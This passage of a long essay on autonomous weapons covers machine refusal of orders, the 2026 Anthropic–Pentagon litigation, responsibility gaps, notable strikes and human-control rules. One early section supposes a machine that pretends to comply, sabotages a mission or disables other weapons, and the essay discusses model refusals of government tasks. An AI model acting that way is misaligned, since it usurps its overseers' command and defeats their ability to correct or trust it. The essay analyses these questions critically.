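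Identical machines could also be a better safeguard against a coup than soldiers. If every copy reliably refused to fire on a parliament, a plotter could not find a more willing battalion. But he could try to replace the software, and for that he would need only the people who control the updates. The safeguard would then depend on how many such people there were and whether any of them would refuse.

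### Authority that nobody gave

A machine may also be wrong to refuse, and in war refusing is not always safe. If an air-defence system mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and refuses to fire, the people under the missile die. Enemies who know what a machine will refuse to attack could also exploit this, for instance by painting red crosses on their ammunition trucks.

A further objection to letting machines refuse orders would apply even to a machine with excellent judgement. Voters choose a government, the government appoints commanders, and commanders delegate some of their authority. Nobody in that chain has authorised the machine to decide which of their lawful orders to carry out. A soldier who refuses can be brought before a court-martial, which decides whether the order was lawful. When a machine refuses, its developer has in effect made the decision months earlier, for thousands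 of copies, without knowing the circumstances.

This objection is weak for orders like Malinki's. No government has the authority to order a massacre, so a machine that refuses to commit one doesn't reduce the government's authority. The objection is much stronger in doubtful cases, where soldiers are also supposed to obey.

An agent fit to refuse an order would also have to do no more than decline it. When a machine declines openly and states which rule the order breaks, the commander is still free to find another way. A machine that pretended to comply, sabotaged the mission or disabled other weapons would be taking command.

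A designer might add an override that lets a named person order the machine to proceed and answer for the decision. That would correct mistaken refusals. But if the commander who gave a criminal order also holds the override, the machine can only record the crime. Giving the override to someone outside the chain of command, such as a military lawyer, would preserve the check but add delay, and an air-defence crew may have only seconds to act.

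### Supplier, model or commander?

These questions reached the courts in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out much of the record in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

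American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

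Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two kinds of reason for the company's refusal. He said Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, which is a claim about competence. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, which is a claim about what the law ought to forbid. Neither reason was that the department had ordered a crime. Anthropic was refusing in advance to support uses that might well be lawful, so its position was closer to a conscientious objector's than to that of a soldier refusing a manifestly unlawful order.

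Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that the concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The department quickly signed a deal with a competitor, OpenAI, that allowed "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*.

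The department's best argument is that the government should decide how the military fights because, unlike a company, it answers to voters. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. No commander could work that way during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

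The department could also have bought from someone else. Air forces don't make conscientious objectors into controllers, and nobody thinks this wrongs them. Amodei had offered to help with the handover, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. But on 27 August she found the punishment unlawful. In her view, the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair process.

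The rulings differ on where the limits were. Lin treated them as terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery, so it could not have stopped a commander from ignoring the terms during an operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual limits by training the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

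There was some evidence for that fear, but not much. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users, although Anthropic had later resolved the problems. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the model a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models, so opacity alone cannot explain why it excluded only one supplier.

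Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's case involved a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

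On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which carried his remarks, also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war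 after the talks collapsed.

Neither court had to decide whether a military model should refuse a manifestly unlawful order. A contract for "any lawful use" does not authorise such an order, so a model that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would stay within the contract. But the department's own lawyers will normally decide which uses are lawful under such a contract, and the administration's lawyers had approved the boat strikes.

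## Who answers when the agent kills wrongly?

An agent that has passed its tests and refuses criminal orders will still sometimes kill the wrong people. When soldiers do this, investigators can ask who fired, who gave the order and what each of them knew. With an autonomous weapon, investigators may find several people who each did their job properly and a machine that nobody can sensibly blame. Andreas Matthias, writing about learning machines in 2004, called this a *responsibility gap*, a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

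"Responsible" can mean several things here. A person is *answerable* for a death if they owe an explanation and perhaps an apology, *blameworthy* if they have done wrong, and *liable* if they must pay or accept a penalty. Someone can be liable without having done wrong, as when a dog bites a visitor despite its owner's precautions.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not misidentified them. It attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. His argument has five steps:

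1. To fight a war justly, someone must bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon decides.
3. The commander who sent the weapon is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.
5. It is therefore unethical to use the weapon.

For the first step, he argues that we owe it to our enemies to have someone accept responsibility for killing them, and that relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. War crimes trials would also stop if nobody could identify the culprits. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, such as anti-personnel mines. This allowance weakens his case. If a weapon nearly always attacks the targets its commander wanted, its rare errors look more like accidents. This is why Simpson and Müller put the fair distribution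 of risk first.

Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are to blame. He says careful ones are not, because they may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and because a machine that learns can make choices they did not foresee. He compares them to parents, whom we do not blame for what their grown-up children do. The comparison is weak. We stop blaming parents because their children have become responsible for their own actions, and the machine is not responsible for what it does.

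He accepts that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. But he argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its choices without determining them, so it would be unfair to punish the commander for those choices. Most of his critics dispute this step.

On his view, the machine cannot take the blame because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that would move us to pity. As Simpson also argued, sending a machine that could suffer like this to war would be no easier to justify than sending a soldier. The Gradient's article on punishing robots notes that people may want to punish machines anyway. It describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people they had lost a game. Of these people, 65% held the robot accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending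 machine accountable. But scrapping a drone might satisfy the public even if the people who built and launched it explained nothing.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible. This comparison can also be used against his argument. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting and using children under 15. Giving a child a rifle is wrong, no matter whom the child then shoots. If using an autonomous weapon is also wrong, the officer who launches one is answerable for that decision, which was fully under his control, even if he may not be guilty of murdering the surrendering soldiers.

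### Responsibility for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders have enough control to be responsible. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone finds enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, mistakes them for legitimate targets and bombs them.

He accepts that responsibility requires control, and he defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound controls that bombing. But the commander who ordered the patrol does not control the bombing of these soldiers, because in similar situations the drone might have recognised the surrender, attacked someone else or found nobody.

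This commander does control whether a drone is sent over the region, and so whether there is any risk that it will bomb someone there. Himmelreich thinks responsibility requires no more control than this. In his example, a killer has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but we would still hold him responsible.

The killer wants someone to die, though, whereas the commander does not want to bomb surrendering men, so Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger are killed. The head of the service may have done nothing wrong, but the ranger's family can fairly ask her why she took the risk. Similarly, the drone's commander is answerable to the families of the dead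 soldiers. He could hardly claim that he foresaw nothing, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes, and he should have known from the tests roughly how often.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it changes what the commander is responsible for. Suppose ten commanders launch identical drones after identical checks, and only one drone bombs surrendering soldiers. All ten took the same risk, and Himmelreich does not claim that the outcome makes that drone's commander more responsible than the others, though the soldiers' families might well think it does.

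Control over a risk also does not distinguish careful commanders from reckless ones. A commander has as much control over whether to launch a drone that goes wrong one time in five as over whether to launch one that goes wrong one time in 100,000. Himmelreich leaves open when an answerable commander is also blameworthy, how improbable an outcome must be to fall outside the risk the commander took, and what difference it makes that armies are complex organisations.

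### Sharing the blame, or accepting it in advance

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. If an autonomous weapon works within that hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does.

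Schieman defends a similar view in *The Soldier's Share* with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. Green and other soldiers left their post, raped a 14-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and murdered her. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and he listed killing Iraqis as his only interest on a form for the combat stress team. His superiors' failure to remove him does not reduce his guilt, but Schieman thinks they share the blame. A commander fails in the same way by sending out a machine despite good evidence that it cannot tell whom to kill.

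Green's superiors had plenty of warning, but blame is harder to divide when nobody did. Suppose a drone misidentifies people in snow. The developer mentions this on page 212 of the manual, the trainers skip that page, the weather officer forecasts rain instead of snow, and the commander launches. Any of them might have prevented the deaths, but none did anything terrible. Even if they all share responsibility, we still have to decide how much each bears, and each can say with some justice that someone else bears more.

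In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that one senior person, such as a president or a general, accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. They grant that this person does not cause the machine's decisions, but argue that punishing her is fair because she agreed to be responsible, much as a ship's captain accepts responsibility for the crew along with the post. She would also have a strong reason to insist on thorough testing. If nobody is willing to accept this responsibility, they argue, the military should not use the weapons.

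Consent may make the punishment fairer to the person who signs, but it does not make her guilty. A court would not let a mother serve her son's sentence for murder, even if she offered. The officers most willing to sign may also be those who understand the risks least. The promise is worth little if the armed forces do not enforce it after a disaster.

Armed forces can remove commanders from their posts without finding them guilty of a crime. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when someone's negligence causes a collision. She loses her command because she was in charge of the ship and of how its crew worked. This penalty seems to suit many errors by autonomous weapons better than a criminal trial does, because it does not require proof that the commander intended the deaths or could have prevented them at the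 last moment.

Filler argues that institutional choices, not the technology, create any accountability gap. Software can record what information it used and which options it rejected, often in more detail than a frightened soldier could remember. But this record only helps to establish what happened, and someone with authority over the people involved still has to act on it.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

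The law already makes commanders criminally liable for some crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is guilty if all of the following are true:

- The commander had effective control of forces that committed crimes within the court's jurisdiction.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing those crimes or were about to.
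- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.
- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The first difficulty is that this rule makes a commander liable only when a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime, however terrible its actions, and the commander is not liable under this rule.

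Legislators could extend the rule to machines, but "should have known" would be hard to apply. Green's superiors had warnings about a particular man, while a drone's commander may have only an error rate. If a drone wrongly attacks someone in 1 of every 1,000 flights, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 1,000 flights is about 63%. The commander should know that such an attack is likely over that many flights, but has no special reason to expect it on any given one. If knowing the error rate were enough for guilt, commanders could be guilty of a crime whenever a drone wrongly attacked someone, but if it were not enough, they would rarely be guilty.

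The duty to punish makes even less sense, because nobody can court-martial software. The law could instead require a commander to ground the drones, report the fault and not fly them again until someone has fixed it. If he kept using the drones after one had attacked people who were surrendering, it would then be fairly easy to show that he should have known they might do it again.

Convicting commanders is difficult even when their subordinates are human. In 2016 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, became the first person the International Criminal Court convicted for command responsibility, over crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him, largely because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could reasonably have done to prevent or punish the crimes.

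### Intent, and what a state owes

Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with carrying out an unlawful attack himself. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill people he knows are civilians is as guilty as one who uses a bomb. The case is more difficult if he hoped the weapon would hit someone else.

The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. That might cover an officer whose weapon hits civilians in most of its attacks, but probably not one whose weapon does so once in a hundred. *Recklessness*, or consciously taking an unreasonable risk, is the legal idea closest to Himmelreich's responsibility for a risk. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians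 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court has generally required more than that.

A state can be responsible without anyone being guilty of a crime. International law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, even if they exceed their orders. The state must make full reparation for violations. A state that fails to take feasible precautions before an attack breaks the law even if nobody meant to hurt civilians, so victims do not have to prove what a drone operator was thinking.

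Victims who seek compensation from a state have to show that it broke the law. If a lawful attack killed civilians by mistake, the state may owe the victims nothing. Often no court will hear their claim. Compensation from the state also would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for the decision to kill.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Heller argues that accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist. A soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake has usually not committed a war crime. Two American strikes show how armed forces treat such deaths when people make all the decisions.

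On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people, including 24 patients and 14 staff. The organisation had given American forces the hospital's coordinates. The crew mistook the hospital for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off without a full briefing, and the aircraft's systems did not have the list of protected sites.

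The American military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but had not known they were firing on a hospital. The military concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties, such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. None faced a court-martial. The United States offered $6,000 to the family of each person killed.

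On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew and analysts followed a white car around Kabul for hours. They believed the driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The drone's missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September. An air force general investigated, found no violation of the law, and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. In December Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the advice of two senior commanders to punish nobody.

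The two strikes killed 52 people. In each case the military knew who had made the decisions, but nobody went on trial. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected Ahmadi's family, because people made the decision to strike.

Sparrow could reply that his condition requires only that someone *can* be held responsible. The Pentagon could have punished the people behind the Kabul strike but chose not to, whereas with an autonomous weapon there might be nobody it could fairly punish. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a response to Heller, likewise acknowledges that a gap already exists but denies that we must accept it. It also questions whether anyone can neatly compare the gap for people with the gap for machines. That seems right, but critics of autonomous weapons still shouldn't assume that a human decision-maker will be held to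 account.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a more recent case. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that it had flown without a link to an operator, steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near the civilians, who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended their deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

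On this account, the drone seems to have crashed on its way to the tanks and did not decide to attack the civilians. The crash is rather like an artillery shell falling short, for which even Sparrow would hold the commander responsible.

Whether anyone committed a crime depends first on whether the petrol station served only civilians. If it did, the people who chose it as a target may have committed the war crime of deliberately attacking a civilian object, whatever happened to the drone afterwards. A prosecutor would not have to prove that they intended the three deaths.

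If the station supplied the Ukrainian army, it may have been a lawful target. The prosecutor would then need another charge, such as launching the attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Sending an experimental drone to blow up propane near people, with no way of calling it back, was risky, but the prosecutor may struggle to prove more than recklessness. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecution unlikely when a weapon kills unforeseeably and unobserved. But the commander could hardly claim that a crash was unforeseeable when the drone was experimental.

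The developers may have known that the drone had trouble avoiding buildings. If so, they share the blame, and a careful army would stop using their product. But under the court's statute, a person who assists a crime is generally guilty only if their purpose was to facilitate it, and carelessness falls well short of that. The case against Nvidia is weaker still, because nothing in this account suggests that the company knew where its chip had gone. If it had knowingly broken export controls, it could be held responsible for that, but this would not make it guilty of the killings.

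The clearest claim is against Russia, which owes reparation if its forces chose an unlawful target or failed to take feasible precautions, whatever the operators intended. A register set up by the Council of Europe already records claims for damage caused by Russia's invasion, but it does not pay them. The International Criminal Court can also prosecute war crimes committed in Ukraine, and in 2024 it issued warrants for senior Russian officials over attacks on the power grid. Russia does not accept the court's authority, an obstacle the families would also face if a pilot had dropped a bomb.

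The drone does create one new problem, a lack of evidence. A pilot can testify and might be captured. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, and an exploding drone may destroy its own records. He wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build such weapons. He criticises the draft that experts prepared for talks in Geneva in November 2026 because it gives those companies no responsibility.

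### Two reasons to want someone to answer

People may demand accountability for the sake of those killed or to protect those who might be killed next. Sparrow treats it mainly as a moral precondition, a form of respect owed to every person killed. A weapon that made almost no mistakes would still fail his test if nobody could be responsible for what it did. On the other view, accountability matters because people who expect to answer for mistakes take more care, so it would matter less if weapons became very reliable for some other reason.

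Respecting the dead and preventing more wrongful deaths can require holding different people responsible. Respect for the dead seems to require finding the person who did wrong and telling the families the truth. Prevention requires an incentive that affects someone who can prevent the next death, and that person may not be the one most to blame for the last. Punishment cannot deter a drone, so the incentive has to affect the people who build, buy and launch it.

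Compensation gives an army a financial reason to make its weapons safer only if the payment for each death exceeds the cost of preventing it. Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones, and one in 500 wrongly kills a civilian, so that 20 civilians die. A better sensor would halve the errors at a cost of $100 per drone, or $1 million. If the army pays $6,000 for each death, as in Kunduz, the sensor saves it only $60,000 in compensation. The payment would have to exceed $100,000 per death for the sensor to save the army money. Compensation on that scale could save ten lives without any officer being blamed, but Sparrow would still say that nobody had been held responsible for the ten remaining deaths.

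Severe personal penalties can also have bad effects. An officer who could go to prison for every mistaken death has a reason not to look for bodies, and armed forces rely heavily on their own troops to report civilian deaths. If the penalties applied only to autonomous weapons, a commander might choose artillery instead, even where it would kill more civilians, because the law would treat those deaths as accidents.

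## Does keeping a human in charge solve the problem?

If an officer has to approve each attack, investigators know whom to question when the wrong people die. Supporters of human control usually also expect the officer to notice when the machine is about to make a mistake, and to stop it. Whether the officer can do so depends on the kind of control they have and what they can see.

### Approval, supervision and limits

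Consider the commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for armoured vehicles. She could control it in any of these ways:

- **Approval:** the weapon finds a vehicle, sends her a picture and waits. It attacks only if she agrees. Military writers say that the human is "in the loop".
- **Supervision:** the weapon attacks unless she stops it. The human is "on the loop".
- **Limits set beforehand:** she decides before launch what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and cannot intervene afterwards. The human is then "out of the loop".

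Approval and supervision can look alike on a screen, but they differ when the commander is distracted. If she doesn't respond, a weapon that needs her approval won't attack, but one she supervises with only a veto will. Both need a working radio link, which an enemy can jam.

Limits set beforehand work without a communications link, but they require a good forecast of what the weapon will encounter. Suppose the weapon mistakes a certain kind of tractor for an armoured vehicle, and one such tractor crosses each square kilometre of the valley every 100 hours. A weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour would meet 0.1 tractors on average. If it searched for ten hours, it would meet two. The commander can make the flawed weapon much safer by shortening its flight, if her estimate of the tractor traffic is roughly right.

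None of these forms always gives the most protection. In Mosul, for instance, an officer's approval did not protect the people sheltering out of sight below the snipers.

### What the American rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main US rules. It requires designers to ensure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

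It does distinguish weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the commander has located a formation in the valley and sends the weapon after it, but autonomous if she sends it to attack any tank of that model.

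Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the armed forces field them. Before fielding, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off the attack or request instructions from an operator. It needs a new review if changes to its software, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval.

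The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need it, provided they target objects and not people. The directive instructs designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate, leaving officials to work out the thresholds. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

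In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy did not amend the directive, but it created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because department policy rather than statute requires the senior review, the strategy may have made the review easier to avoid.

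The Pentagon has not published its new targeting doctrine, which was approved in April 2026, but Bloomberg journalists read it and NDTV carried their report. According to the doctrine, people currently initiate actions, but the military will move towards systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then supervise actions instead of approving them. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", though it warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice, but the doctrine suggests that this may change.

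On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new edition by early December. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary. A commander might meet that standard by grounding a fleet of drones after one had attacked the wrong people. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system troops depend on, which echoes the dispute with Anthropic.

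*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike does what the directive's definition describes, even though it carries no explosives. Including it would close an important gap, but CSIS's proposed definition still covers only systems that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It would probably exclude software that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer rarely disagreed.

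Rules also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons. Even so, the department can hardly supervise a system well if the people building it don't know whether anyone will monitor it.

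The Pentagon plans to expand its use of such systems quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027. Some in Congress want a firmer rule first. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June meant to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force.

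### Britain, the Red Cross and Geneva

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. According to the training card *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, JSP 936 requires suitably qualified staff, systems whose behaviour operators can understand and predict, and assessment throughout a system's life. Since 2022, British policy has rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase, this wording does not specify whether a person must approve an attack, supervise it or only set limits beforehand.

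Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under the restrictions it has proposed since 2021, the permitted weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where civilians are absent. The restrictions would also limit how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon operates, and require that a human be able to intervene in time.

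A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out the classifier in the earlier example, which picks out 95 fighters and 95 civilians in a town. Some mistakes would still be possible, because a weapon that attacks only vehicles can kill whoever is inside.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The draft they were considering in 2026 grew out of a "rolling text" that the chair of an expert group revised after each round of talks. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the others. The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with "control", which many other governments prefer. It mentioned limits on targets, duration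 and area among the ways to achieve this.

In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal status. It did not authorise them to negotiate a binding treaty, although one remains possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, Anews reports, and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

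*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) notes that the many international principles on military AI "overlap" and are not binding. The paper considers human agency throughout a system's life, including long before an operator sees a target. This usefully corrects the usual debate's focus on the final decision, but most of the paper's proposals still depend on somebody being able to recognise a mistake.

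### When the robot disagrees

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this ability in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking the target as an enemy or an ally. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether the target was an enemy or an ally and decide whether to fire a missile.

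The researchers showed participants pictures of the destruction caused by drone strikes and of civilian victims, including children, and urged them to treat the task as if it were real. After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answers. Nobody told them that the robot's responses were random.

The first experiment had 135 participants and compared a robot in the room with one on a screen, which made no difference. The second had 423 participants and compared robots that looked more or less human. The most human-looking robot was slightly more persuasive than the least human-looking one. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in well over half of cases in the first experiment and in about two-thirds in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right about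 half the time. They also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was no indication that they were right.

Changing one's mind could be reasonable. Suppose a participant knows that her memory is right 70% of the time and believes that the robot is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree, either the robot is right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or the reverse (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). The robot is then right in about 79% of disagreements (0.27 / 0.34), so she should follow it. The participants' mistake was to assume without any evidence that the robot was reliable.

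If a machine usually makes better decisions than its human supervisor, a supervisor who overrules it on the same evidence will usually make things worse. The supervisor helps mainly by having information the machine lacks, or by recognising the kinds of case in which it tends to fail.

The town example shows what weak supervision might achieve. Suppose an officer reviews all 190 people the classifier flagged as fighters, half of whom are civilians. His first judgement is right 70% of the time, and when he disagrees with the classifier he defers to it two times in three, whether or not it is right. He would save only about 22 of the 95 civilians and would also spare about 10 of the 95 fighters. Civilians would still make up 46% of those attacked, down from 50%.

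These figures only illustrate the problem, and a trained officer with a clear video might do much better. Holbrook's participants judged from a glimpse, had no training for the task, and faced no punishment for a wrong answer. But they were not tired or frightened, and nobody was shooting at their friends.

### Who defers to the machine?

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, aiming for a representative sample of each population, and published their analysis plan beforehand. Participants had to identify aircraft as belonging to their own side or the enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how well tested they said the system was.

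The researchers looked for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and its opposite, *algorithm aversion*. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the system was described.

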